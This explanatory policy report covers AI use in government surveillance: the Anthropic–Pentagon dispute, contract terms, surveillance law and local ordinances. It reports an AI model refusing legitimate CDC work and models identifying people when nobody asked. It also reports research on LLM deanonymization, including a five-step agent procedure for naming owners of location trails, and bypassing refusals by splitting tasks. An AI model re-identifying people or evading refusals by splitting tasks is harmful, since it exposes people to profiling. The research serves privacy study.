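The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic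 might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorized. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

The judges faced different legal questions, but they also disagreed about the danger. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it and that the department and cloud providers test each new version. The D.C. Circuit majority left it to the defense secretary to weigh that danger.

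Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

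Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave use restrictions weak. It would protect a company's right to argue for a limit, but the department could still deny that company the contract and buy from someone else.

### OpenAI's terms and the eight deals

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the department broke with Anthropic. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes but cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and weapons. After critics objected that this left room for surveillance with purchased data, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional terms in early March. These bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal information. Altman said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies could not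 use the service without a further change to the contract.

These terms deal with purchased data more directly than any other limit in this section. Their weakness is that a violation requires intent. Suppose an analyst looking for a foreign agent asks the model to compare the movements of every phone in a neighborhood. The search would examine thousands of Americans, but the department could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

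In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security writes that most AI companies have accepted the department's position that the law already bars mass surveillance, and that OpenAI and some others say their deals ban mass surveillance. The phrase "lawful operational use" does not include OpenAI's March terms, so the value of those terms depends on whether they also govern work on the classified networks.

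The agreements are an example of displacement. One company refused to drop a limit, and the department found eight others to supply its classified networks. A department that disliked all their terms could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the seller's ongoing involvement.

### Who should decide

The administration's main argument is about democratic authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", decisions that he said belong to the commander in chief and the American people. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An official who has to call a contractor in the middle of an operation has a legitimate complaint, and voters cannot remove the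 contractor.

Anthropic replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the company had never tried to limit particular operations ad hoc. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another vendor. On this view, a company that declines to sell a product for two purposes has no veto, since the buyer can go elsewhere. This argument was much stronger before January 9, when Hegseth required the same clause in every AI contract.

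The department also argued that the restriction was unnecessary. Its chief technology officer said that the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. If so, agreeing to the term would not seem to restrict the department any further, though it could still reasonably object because the seller could then claim a say in what the term means. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", which implies that the term ruled out something lawful.

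Amodei agreed with that implication. He wrote to the department that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written for it. According to Just Security, he gave the example of buying records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and said that AI can assemble such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. He also said that Claude might collect more information on Americans than its user intended.

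The usual remedy for an outdated law is to change it. A company's usage policy is a poor substitute because the company can rewrite it for business reasons, and it binds only that company's customers. Supporters of the restriction can reply that Congress has tried for years to change the law on purchased data without success, and that a contract term is available now. Both points are correct, so the term is most useful as a temporary measure. The Pentagon's claim that the law already covers the problem depends on what the department counts as surveillance.

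### Whether purchased data counts as surveillance

The department does not count its purchases of Americans' data as mass domestic surveillance, because it does not compel anyone to hand over the data. Just Security lists some of the purchases this excludes. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases shows people's browsing history.

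Suppose an Army intelligence unit buys the month of phone records from around the courthouse protest and asks a language model who attended more than one rally, where they live and who they travel with. Under Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, the unit needs a purpose such as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Just Security argues that officials can stretch that purpose to cover domestic groups by alleging foreign ties. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence program kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, many of them civil rights and antiwar activists.

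If the unit has such a purpose and its lawyers approve the purchase, each limit would apply differently:

| Limit | Would it stop the search? | What is in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Probably, on Anthropic's view of purchased data | Whether one protest is "mass" |
| Any lawful use | No | Whether the foreign connection is genuine |
| OpenAI's March terms | Yes, if the tracking of Americans is deliberate | Whether the Americans were the target |
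| GSA's June license, if it applied to the contract | Only if the work falls outside the contract's scope | How broadly the agency wrote the scope |

An any-lawful-use clause sets no limits beyond the law itself, and *Chatrie* left open whether the government conducts a search when it buys data. A court ruling that it does would immediately narrow every any-lawful-use clause in force. Without such a ruling, a company can promise that its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, and the department can accept that promise and still run the model on data it bought.

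### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The president can also limit how agencies use AI on classified systems. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI with a framework that prohibited some uses outright, including tracking people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech and assembly. The ban applied however the agency had obtained the data, so it would have covered purchased records. The word "solely" weakened it, since an official could usually cite another reason, such as a risk of violence. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing for Just Security, calls the Biden documents an important step but says they gave agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

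On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded both documents and issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires that national security uses of AI "always be consistent with" civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, but does not specify how agencies should ensure this. A new framework with safeguards was due in September 2026.

The general requirement has the same weakness as an any-lawful-use clause, because an agency that believes a purchase is lawful will also believe that its use of the data is consistent with the law. To change the outcome of the courthouse search, the new framework would have to explicitly mention purchased data or forbid a use regardless of the data's source.

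### The warrant test in the 2027 defense bill

One of the surveillance limits proposed for the 2027 version of Congress's annual defense authorization bill is tied to activities "that would require a warrant". Such a statute would have one advantage over a seller's policy, because it would apply whichever company supplied the model.

The limit's effect on purchased data depends on how officials read those five words. The department would ask whether it needs a warrant for what it is actually doing. It holds that buying data requires no warrant, and running software on data it already has ordinarily requires none either. On that reading, the Army unit could search the courthouse records without breaching the limit, and the statute would forbid AI only where the Constitution or another law already required a warrant.

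A court or inspector general might instead ask whether the government would need a warrant to get the same information from the company that first collected it. After *Chatrie*, it generally would for phone locations, so the courthouse search would be unlawful under this reading. But the reading would probably not cover payment records, which the third-party doctrine still governs. A model could therefore search protesters' Venmo transactions instead.

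Congress could settle the first problem by stating that the limit applies to information the government buys but would otherwise need a warrant to obtain by compulsion. To cover payment records as well, the bill would have to list kinds of data, as Montana's law does. Foreign intelligence needs separate treatment because FISA lets the government collect a good deal without an ordinary warrant, so a limit written only in terms of warrants might not restrict that work.

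Because the warrant test uses an existing legal standard, the Pentagon cannot easily object that it adds a new restriction. For the same reason, the test would change little on the department's reading.

### How a seller could detect a breach

Anthropic had no way to tell whether the Pentagon was following its usage policy. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the scores stay with the government and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. Lin therefore described Anthropic's policy as "a purely contractual limit".

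News of possible misuse can still reach a seller by word of mouth. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the department's operational software suppliers. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the department still cited the comment as a reason for the designation. Asking about such rumors is the only monitoring available to a seller, and after this case other companies may prefer not to ask.

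A contract could give a seller better information in several ways, each with its own cost:

- **Counts from an automatic monitor.** Software on the classified network could flag prompts that look like surveillance of Americans and send out only monthly totals. The seller would see a jump from ten flags to ten thousand without seeing a prompt. But a request to summarize a phone's movements looks the same whether its owner is a foreign officer or a protester in Ohio, so the monitor would need to know which dataset the records came from.
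- **Cleared employees.** The seller's own staff, with security clearances, could review samples of use on the network. OpenAI said that its first deal would involve cleared staff and safety software under its own control. Amodei, a competitor, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo. Such employees could recognize a breach but might not be free to tell their company's leadership about it.
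- **An inspector general.** The contract could require the department's inspector general to audit the logs each year and tell the seller whether it found violations. This reveals the least about operations and leaves the judgment with a government official. The main drawback is that the inspector general would apply the department's definition of surveillance unless the contract supplied another.

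GSA's March draft took the opposite approach. It called for "eyes off" handling, which would let a company's staff look at government data only as strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident, and so not to check for breaches of a usage policy. This is a sensible default because it protects the government's secrets and the privacy of anyone whose records an agency enters. The draft also required tools for keeping detailed records of processing and summaries of the model's intermediate steps, with links to the sources it used. Those records would let an auditor reconstruct the courthouse search, but they would belong to the agency that ran it.

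A seller could also enforce a limit without monitoring the agency's use, by training the model to refuse prohibited requests. This would work even on a network the seller cannot access. But models also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. An agency could also get around a refusal by splitting a surveillance task into requests that each look innocent.

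Training a model to refuse has also become legally risky. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation because the department feared that Anthropic would design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorized. A refusal that the company disclosed and the department accepted in the contract would not fit that description, but one that the department had rejected in negotiations would come close, even if the company disclosed it.

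If a seller learned of a breach, it could sue or decline to renew the contract. Anthropic could not switch off the copy of Claude already on the department's systems, so its strongest practical penalty would be to withhold the next version.

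## What AI can extract from commercial data

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about bulk analysis of purchased records, which agencies had done for years with older software. Intelligence agencies combined such records in platforms like Palantir's Gotham, and ICE used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to find unknown connections between people and organizations. According to Just Security, these tools mostly matched datasets on a shared identifier. If a broker's file and a visa file contained the same phone number, the software could join them. Analysts first had to sort the information into categories such as names and phone numbers, and records with no shared identifier stayed unconnected.

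A language model can read a post, a transcript or a report in its original form. If someone writes under a false name about working in a dental practice, coaching girls' hockey and commuting by ferry, a model with web search can look for the one person who fits all three details, even though no single detail identifies the writer. It can also guess traits the writer never mentioned, such as their politics. An analyst can start from a trait and ask who in a dataset has it. One of Just Security's examples is asking for everyone likely to take part in a protest against ICE.

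### Naming the owner of a location trail

Location data without names was never very anonymous. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million mobile phone users. Identifying those people would still require linking their location records to names. Krumm tried to do this in 2007 with two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers. He estimated where each driver lived, looked up the location in a free online directory, and named about 5% of them correctly. The rate was low partly because the software of the time often turned coordinates into the wrong address, and the directory had no listing for many of the correct addresses.

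Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recount this history and report a test in which AI agents did the whole job. An agent is a model that can search the web and work through many steps on its own. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial location data around each person's real home and workplace, modeled on a real broker's dataset. The agents received only this data and proceeded as follows:

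1. They took the place with the most records at night and on weekends as the home, and the busiest place during weekday working hours as the workplace.
2. They converted both places to street addresses.
3. They checked a national register to see what kind of building the home was, and could stop if it was a large apartment block.
4. They searched public directories for people at that address and ranked them by how well they fit both places.
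5. They looked for confirmation on social media and other public sources, then gave a name, a household or no answer.

The agents gave 19 names, and 18 were right. The researchers' own searches suggested that public sources were enough to identify only 25 of the 43 volunteers, so the agents found 72% of those who could be identified this way. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes.

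The sample was small, and the method relied on a Swiss building register that some countries lack. Real location data is messier, although it shows visits to clubs and churches that could help confirm a name. But the AI agents could use only the public web. An ICE officer with a subscription to a people-search product like CLEAR could look up the residents of an address in seconds without AI. A language model therefore adds little for one phone whose owner lives alone in a house. It is more useful for a million phones, many of whose owners live in shared buildings, because someone has to weigh the evidence in each unclear case.

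### Matching people by what they write

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do the same with text. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision) and it found 67% of the 338 users (its recall). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

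They also tried matching in bulk, which is closer to what an agency with two large datasets would do. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, they looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarized each person, and software converted the summaries into numbers and picked out the 100 most similar accounts for each profile. A second model chose the most likely match, and a stronger one checked the choice and rated its confidence. With the confidence cutoff set so that 99% of the accepted matches were right, the method still found 45% of the matching accounts. An older method, which compared listed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

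People who link their accounts publicly are not trying to hide, so these rates are probably too high for people who are, as the researchers acknowledge. They project that recall at 90% precision would fall only to about 45% in a pool of a million accounts, but no one has tested a pool that large.

Search histories can also reveal who people are. In 2006 AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, chose 40 of these histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which users had searched for their own names. An AI agent with web access made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The rate for ordinary users must be lower, because the researchers chose promising histories. The result is still relevant to purchased browsing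 records, which contain similar clues.

The advantage over older methods is largest when little data is available. Ko and colleagues also gave models a few slightly altered film ratings and asked them to find the matching customer among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% for an older method that researchers had designed for this task. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time.

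### Redacted interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had a model search for the publications. The model matched six interviews to specific publications, some of them theses with a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues later ran their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two incorrectly. Anthropic told Li that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard" and that the participants had consented to the release of their transcripts.

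Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish. Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews for *AgentDoxx* and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches because the real names are not public. Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews, based on real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, to create a test with known answers. The five best of 15 model setups identified 47% to 48% of these people. They had also put themselves in public view, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole population.

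Ordinary redaction did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 transcripts that at least one model had already solved and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them, because a job description, a project and a date together were often enough. Two of the five best setups used open-weight models, so a company could not cut off access for an agency that misused them. Three open-weight models also identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

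### Inferring what people did not disclose

An agency may care more about a person's opinions than their name. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats using up to 100 of each person's recent comments from across Reddit. The sample was 2,000 users, half of them popular commenters in a conservative forum and half in a Democratic one. The study measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall, and on which random guessing would score 0.5. Using only comments from forums that were not about politics, the model scored 0.61 when it judged one forum at a time. It scored 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgments about each user, which means it was right about roughly four people in five.

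Comments about religion, economics and health revealed more about users' politics than comments about sports or music, and words such as "Tesla" also gave clues. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because every user was an active partisan and the model had only two options. People with mixed or weak views would be harder to classify. But GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may do better.

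Agents can also compile a file on a person whose name they already have. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts about each person in 21 minutes for less than $3. Of these facts, 93% were correct, so each file contained about seven errors on average. Human experts spent 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct.

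*Profiling for Pennies* also suggests that a model's refusals offer limited protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests when run through Google's research product, but refused only 3% of the time when the researchers' own software divided the work into searching, reading and note-taking. Models can identify people even when nobody asks them to. Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 harmless-looking analysis tasks with records that contained enough clues to identify someone, and it named the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

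### The cost of a million profiles

Lermen and colleagues stress that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would use, and that the main change is the cost. Suppose an agency wants a short profile of each of a million people, and a model reads 9,000 tokens of records about each person and writes 1,000. Tokens are the word fragments by which companies price text, and 10,000 of them are about 7,500 words. Chen and colleagues quote prices for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, of $0.626 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, reading nine billion tokens would cost $5,634 and writing one billion would cost $5,000. The total is about $10,600, or about one cent per person.

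An analyst who spent an hour on each of a million people would need 500 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

| Who does the work | Effort per person | For a million people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | One hour | 500 years of work; $50 million at $50 an hour |
| Analyst as fast as the human experts above | 18 minutes | About 150 years of work; $15 million |
| Language model reading prepared records | 10,000 tokens | About $10,600 |
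| Agent naming the owner of a location trail | 17 minutes and $2.24 | $2.24 million; 12 days if 1,000 agents run at once |

Even a model that cost ten times as much would do the job for about $106,000. The estimate leaves out the price of the data and of running a model on a classified network. It also assumes that someone has already condensed the records. A phone that reports its position every five minutes produces more than 8,600 records a month, far too many to fit in 10,000 tokens, so ordinary software would first have to reduce them to a list of places and times.

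No agency would have hired people to do 500 years of this work. Officials had to choose whom to investigate and usually needed a reason. At a cent per person, an agency can profile everyone in a city and then look for reasons to investigate them.

### A hundred targets among a million people

Rare kinds of people, such as those planning an attack, are hard to find even when profiles are cheap. Suppose that 100 of the million people are planning an attack, and that a model reading everyone's records flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on the list would be an attacker.

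The list might still be useful, because checking it at an hour per person would take about five years of analysts' work, compared with 500 to check everyone. But about 10,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. A second, equally accurate test would cut the list to about 198 people, about half of them attackers, if its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice, a second model that read the same wrong address or misleading post would probably make many of the same mistakes.

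The high precision in the experiments is therefore a poor guide to this kind of search. In the test with 89,000 accounts, every person the model looked for was in the pool. Lermen and colleagues point out that when the person is unlikely to be in the pool, almost any match the model proposes is likely to be wrong.

False alarms are a strong argument against using AI to predict terrorism, but they are much less of an obstacle to profiling political opponents, because opponents are far more common than terrorists. Suppose that 200,000 of the million people hold a political view an official dislikes, and that a model recognizes 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, roughly the accuracy Lee and colleagues measured. It would flag 320,000 people, half of whom would hold the view. The list would be useless as evidence against any one person, but it might satisfy an official who wants to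 know which neighborhoods to watch or whose tax returns to audit.

### Bad data and overconfident models

Broker records are often out of date. People move, sell their phones or lend them to relatives, and an old address can remain in a file for years. An agent that starts from a wrong address can identify the wrong person even if its reasoning is sound. In the Swiss test, one wrong name came from an incorrect match between a person and an address, and in another case the agents inferred the wrong house number and identified the wrong household.

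Models can also disregard evidence that they have the wrong person. In one experiment, Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the transcripts with plausible false ones. This cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but several models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. They were right to do so because the researchers had planted the false details, but a model that dismissed a real mismatch in the same way would identify the wrong person.

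The evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. Just Security cites a study of five language models that overestimated by 20% to 60% the probability that their answers were right. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4's guesses about Reddit users agreed with human judgment 85% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 100% at the highest. Wen and Li found that reliability depends on the model. For six setups that could search the web, names marked high confidence or better were right 89% to 97% of the time. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers marked "high" were right only 44% of the time, and those marked "very high" were right 97% of the time.

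The reliability of a model's stated confidence also depended on web access. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash could search, 99% of the answers it rated "very high" confidence were right, compared with only 55% without search. An agency that moved a model to a network with no internet connection could therefore get much less accurate answers with the same confidence rating. The agency would have to test the model again on that network, using cases with known answers.

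An analyst is supposed to catch these errors, but people tend to assume a computer's output is correct. Checking is also harder when a model's conclusion rests on dozens of small clues than when two files contain the same phone number. Just Security adds that an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a flag that proves right than for acting on one that proves wrong. Someone wrongly flagged could then lose an immigration benefit or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

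### What agencies are known to do

The experiments show what is possible with public text and imitation location data. Much less is publicly known about what agencies do, and the best-documented case is closer to the older matching tools than to the methods in the experiments.

ICE uses a Palantir system called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that, according to internal ICE materials that 404 Media reviewed, the tool maps potential deportation targets, compiles files on them and scores how likely each address is to be current. It draws on government databases, data brokers and the open internet. Officers have testified to using it to find "target rich" areas.

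The Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE as only a source of standardized address data, not a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. Under the budget office's rules, that description exempts ELITE from the stricter safeguards for high-impact systems. The address scores show that ICE knows some of its data is unreliable, but the public does not know how accurate the scores are or how officers use them. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the privacy impact assessment that the law requires for ELITE. ICE also gave new employees access to restricted information in the system before they passed background checks.

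Contract records indicate that ICE plans to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data to feed into a Palantir system (Cox, 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*).

The clearest evidence that an agency wanted a language model to analyze bulk commercial data comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. The company refused a request to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. According to Yank-Jacobs (2026), The Atlantic reported that the data could include people's movements, credit card transactions and Google searches. These reports are evidence of a request, but they do not establish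 that the Pentagon has carried out the analysis with another company's model.

Evidence about other intelligence agencies is mostly indirect. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* relies on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, mainly about Britain. It concludes that agencies "appear to be using AI" to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably map relationships and predict movements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarize material and pick out key information. The closest reported parallel to the experiments on political views is "Catch and Revoke", a 2025 American program that reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students.

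## How each control would fare against AI analysis

Many police departments and federal agencies could start the kinds of analysis in those experiments without signing a new contract. They already hold large amounts of personal data, and their office software increasingly comes with a language model. Most purchasing rules take effect when an agency acquires a tool or a dataset, so whether they limit AI analysis depends on how the agency gets the AI.

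The table covers six kinds of control and five ways this can happen, and each cell shows whether the rule would be triggered. An asterisk marks an answer based on an official decision or a documented case. The other answers are inferences from the wording of the rules, which a court or a city attorney might read differently. The row on agency policy uses ODNI's rules, and the row on purchase bans uses the House's 2024 bill.

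| Control | Agency buys a new dataset | Staff point an assistant they already have at the data | An update adds AI to an existing tool | Another agency or a contractor runs the query | AI infers new facts from data already held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval ordinance | Probably, in Oakland and San Diego | Not in Seattle*; probably in Oakland | In Seattle, if staff call the change material* | Contractor, yes; another agency, usually no | Possibly in Oakland; rarely in San Diego |
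| Facial recognition ban | Only if it includes face matches | Only if the assistant matches faces | Yes, if the update can match faces* | Depends on the ban's verbs* | Only for inferences from faces or bodies, in Oakland |
| Data-sharing terms | No | No | No | Yes, if it searches through the vendor* | No |
| Agency data policy | Yes, if the data is sensitive* | No | No | Not if another intelligence agency supplied the data | No |
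| Ban on buying data | Yes, for the kinds it lists | No | Only if the update brings bought data | Yes, if bought records change hands | No |
| Seller's use restriction | No | Yes, for that seller's model | Yes, for that seller's model | Yes, if the terms bind whoever runs the model | Yes, for that seller's model |

### A new dataset

Most of these rules are designed to cover data purchases. Payment triggers the House bill, and acquiring sensitive data triggers ODNI's policy. Oakland police need the council's approval before they sign an agreement to acquire surveillance technology "or the information it provides", so they could not avoid a vote by buying records instead of a search tool. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) has a similar effect because it defines surveillance technology to include a tool's "product", such as data or a report.

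The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), the current CCOPS model bill, goes further and prohibits the purchase. A city that adopted it could not contract with a company for surveillance data the company generated and owns if anyone pays for the data.

Even where the trigger works, it applies only once, at purchase. An agency that buys a month of phone locations to study one robbery has satisfied the rule, and it can later use the same file to answer any question a language model can handle.

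### An assistant the agency already has

Approval ordinances are most likely to work when AI is sold as a separate surveillance product. According to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, police in Somerville withdrew their request for BriefCam, a video-analysis program, after the city council pushed back during the approval process. The same group, which campaigns for these laws, reports that the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned partnership between Amazon Ring and the police in neighboring Cambridge. These are among the few named cases in which an ordinance deterred an acquisition.

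General-purpose assistants are harder to cover with rules that define surveillance software by its purpose. Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) covers software "designed or primarily intended to be used for the purpose of surveillance". In April 2025, city staff applied that definition to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word and Excel and can draw on the user's files. According to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025), staff asked whether Copilot's "primary purpose" was to observe or analyze identifiable people in a way likely to raise civil liberties concerns, and answered no. They then marked the remaining questions, including whether the tool raises such concerns in practice, as not applicable.

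The answer is a reasonable description of the product, since most people use Copilot to draft and summarize. But suppose an officer opens a spreadsheet of license plate records and asks the assistant which cars were near two different rallies. The officer would be conducting surveillance with a tool that the city does not class as surveillance technology. Seattle's council could still change that, because the ordinance lets it designate any technology as surveillance technology at any time, but it would first have to learn of the use.

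Seattle's accounts would not help, because Copilot comes with the Microsoft 365 subscription that most local governments already have, according to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026). The mayor paused a citywide rollout that March and later approved it, with plans for an auditing process and a public AI register, as Cities Today's *Seattle approves Copilot for city staff* reports. PubliCola, a local news site, reports that the police already had permission to use certain generative AI applications after a standard security and privacy review. The city's technology director at the time told it that there "aren't any penalties, per se" for departments that misuse AI tools.

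Oakland's definition adds the word "used". It covers software "used, designed, or primarily intended" to analyze information about identifiable people, so an ordinary assistant should count as surveillance technology once an officer uses it that way. Oakland's police also need approval to use the information from an existing tool "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location not previously approved". Under that wording, they could ask Copilot about plate records only if a policy allowed it. Nobody appears to have tested this reading in court.

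San Diego has the same three words but weakens them considerably. Its 2024 text exempts software that the police use "to analyze approved or exempted surveillance technology and its associated data". The department's records systems are exempt, so officers could apparently run a language model over years of police reports without asking the council. They would need approval only if they used data from an approved tool for a purpose that the tool's policy doesn't cover.

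Portland, Oregon, based its limit on who uses the tool. The city approved Copilot in April 2026 for employees outside the Police Bureau. Kaye (2026), in *Portland police are banned from using AI*, found records that police and city technology staff met at least eight times between May and September to plan for police use. One record described police use as "feasible", and another indicated that more than 1,000 people in the bureau could eventually have access. A police spokesman said the project was still in a discovery phase and the bureau was short of staff. The records are evidence of planning, not a breach. Still, police needed someone to change the rule before they could use Copilot, and a purchasing rule could not have had that effect because the city already had the software.

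Officers can also use a chatbot that their department never acquired. A free account on a personal phone involves no purchase, so only a rule on use could apply to it. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, searched for police guidance on such use and found none from a fusion center, a state attorney general or a state office that administers the FBI's data rules. The June 2026 version of the FBI's security policy for criminal justice data has no rule on generative AI. KNKX obtained chat logs in which Seattle employees used ChatGPT without authorization, mostly to draft emails and grant applications.

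### A software update

Seattle has the most developed rule on updates. Its ordinance requires an updated impact report for "any material change in surveillance capabilities," but not for routine patches. If a security patch adds surveillance features, the department can install it but can't use those features until the council approves them, unless the city's technology chief decides that using them is unavoidable. If a vendor added plain-language searching to a plate reader system, this rule should prevent police from using the new search right away.

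Much depends on which changes staff consider material. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies. One, a Fire Department drone, needed a new impact report, and staff placed 13 others under existing reports or exemptions. These included Passware Kit Ultimate, which detects and decrypts encrypted files. Staff decided it was not a material change because it was similar to phone-extraction tools the council had already approved. That may be right, but it shows how a broadly written approval can cover new functions. The police also got a mobile app for Axon's platform under the ordinance's exemption for body-worn cameras. If Axon added AI analysis to that platform, the city might treat it as exempt too, although the report does not address such a case.

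Staff can review only the features they know about. Seattle's police said a video system might use object and clothing recognition, and a volunteer review group called this a "slippery slope". The Urbanist reported a further concern that it would be hard to know whether the software could do things not listed in the police department's report.

San Diego mostly relies on disclosure after the fact. Its annual reports must list the updates that expanded or reduced a tool's capabilities and give the reasons. A new contract that expands a tool's capabilities goes back through public review, but an automatic update under an existing contract does not, as long as police keep to the approved purposes. The council could learn of an AI feature up to a year after officers began using it.

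Bans on facial recognition hold up better against software updates because they cover the function itself, whatever product performs it. San Francisco's first ban even covered the facial recognition features built into the city's own devices. Plate reader contracts hold up less well. Monroe's, for example, leaves upgrades largely to Flock.

### A query that someone else runs

Seattle's ordinance also applies when a department has an outside party buy or run surveillance technology for it. A contractor who analyzed phone records for the police would therefore need the same approval as the police, but an agency that did the analysis for its own reasons and shared the results would not. Oakland and San Diego expressly state that their ordinances do not stop police from receiving evidence that others obtained with surveillance technology.

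San Diego also exempts the work that city employees do on federal task forces, so a detective assigned to one could apparently use a federal AI system that the council had refused to buy.

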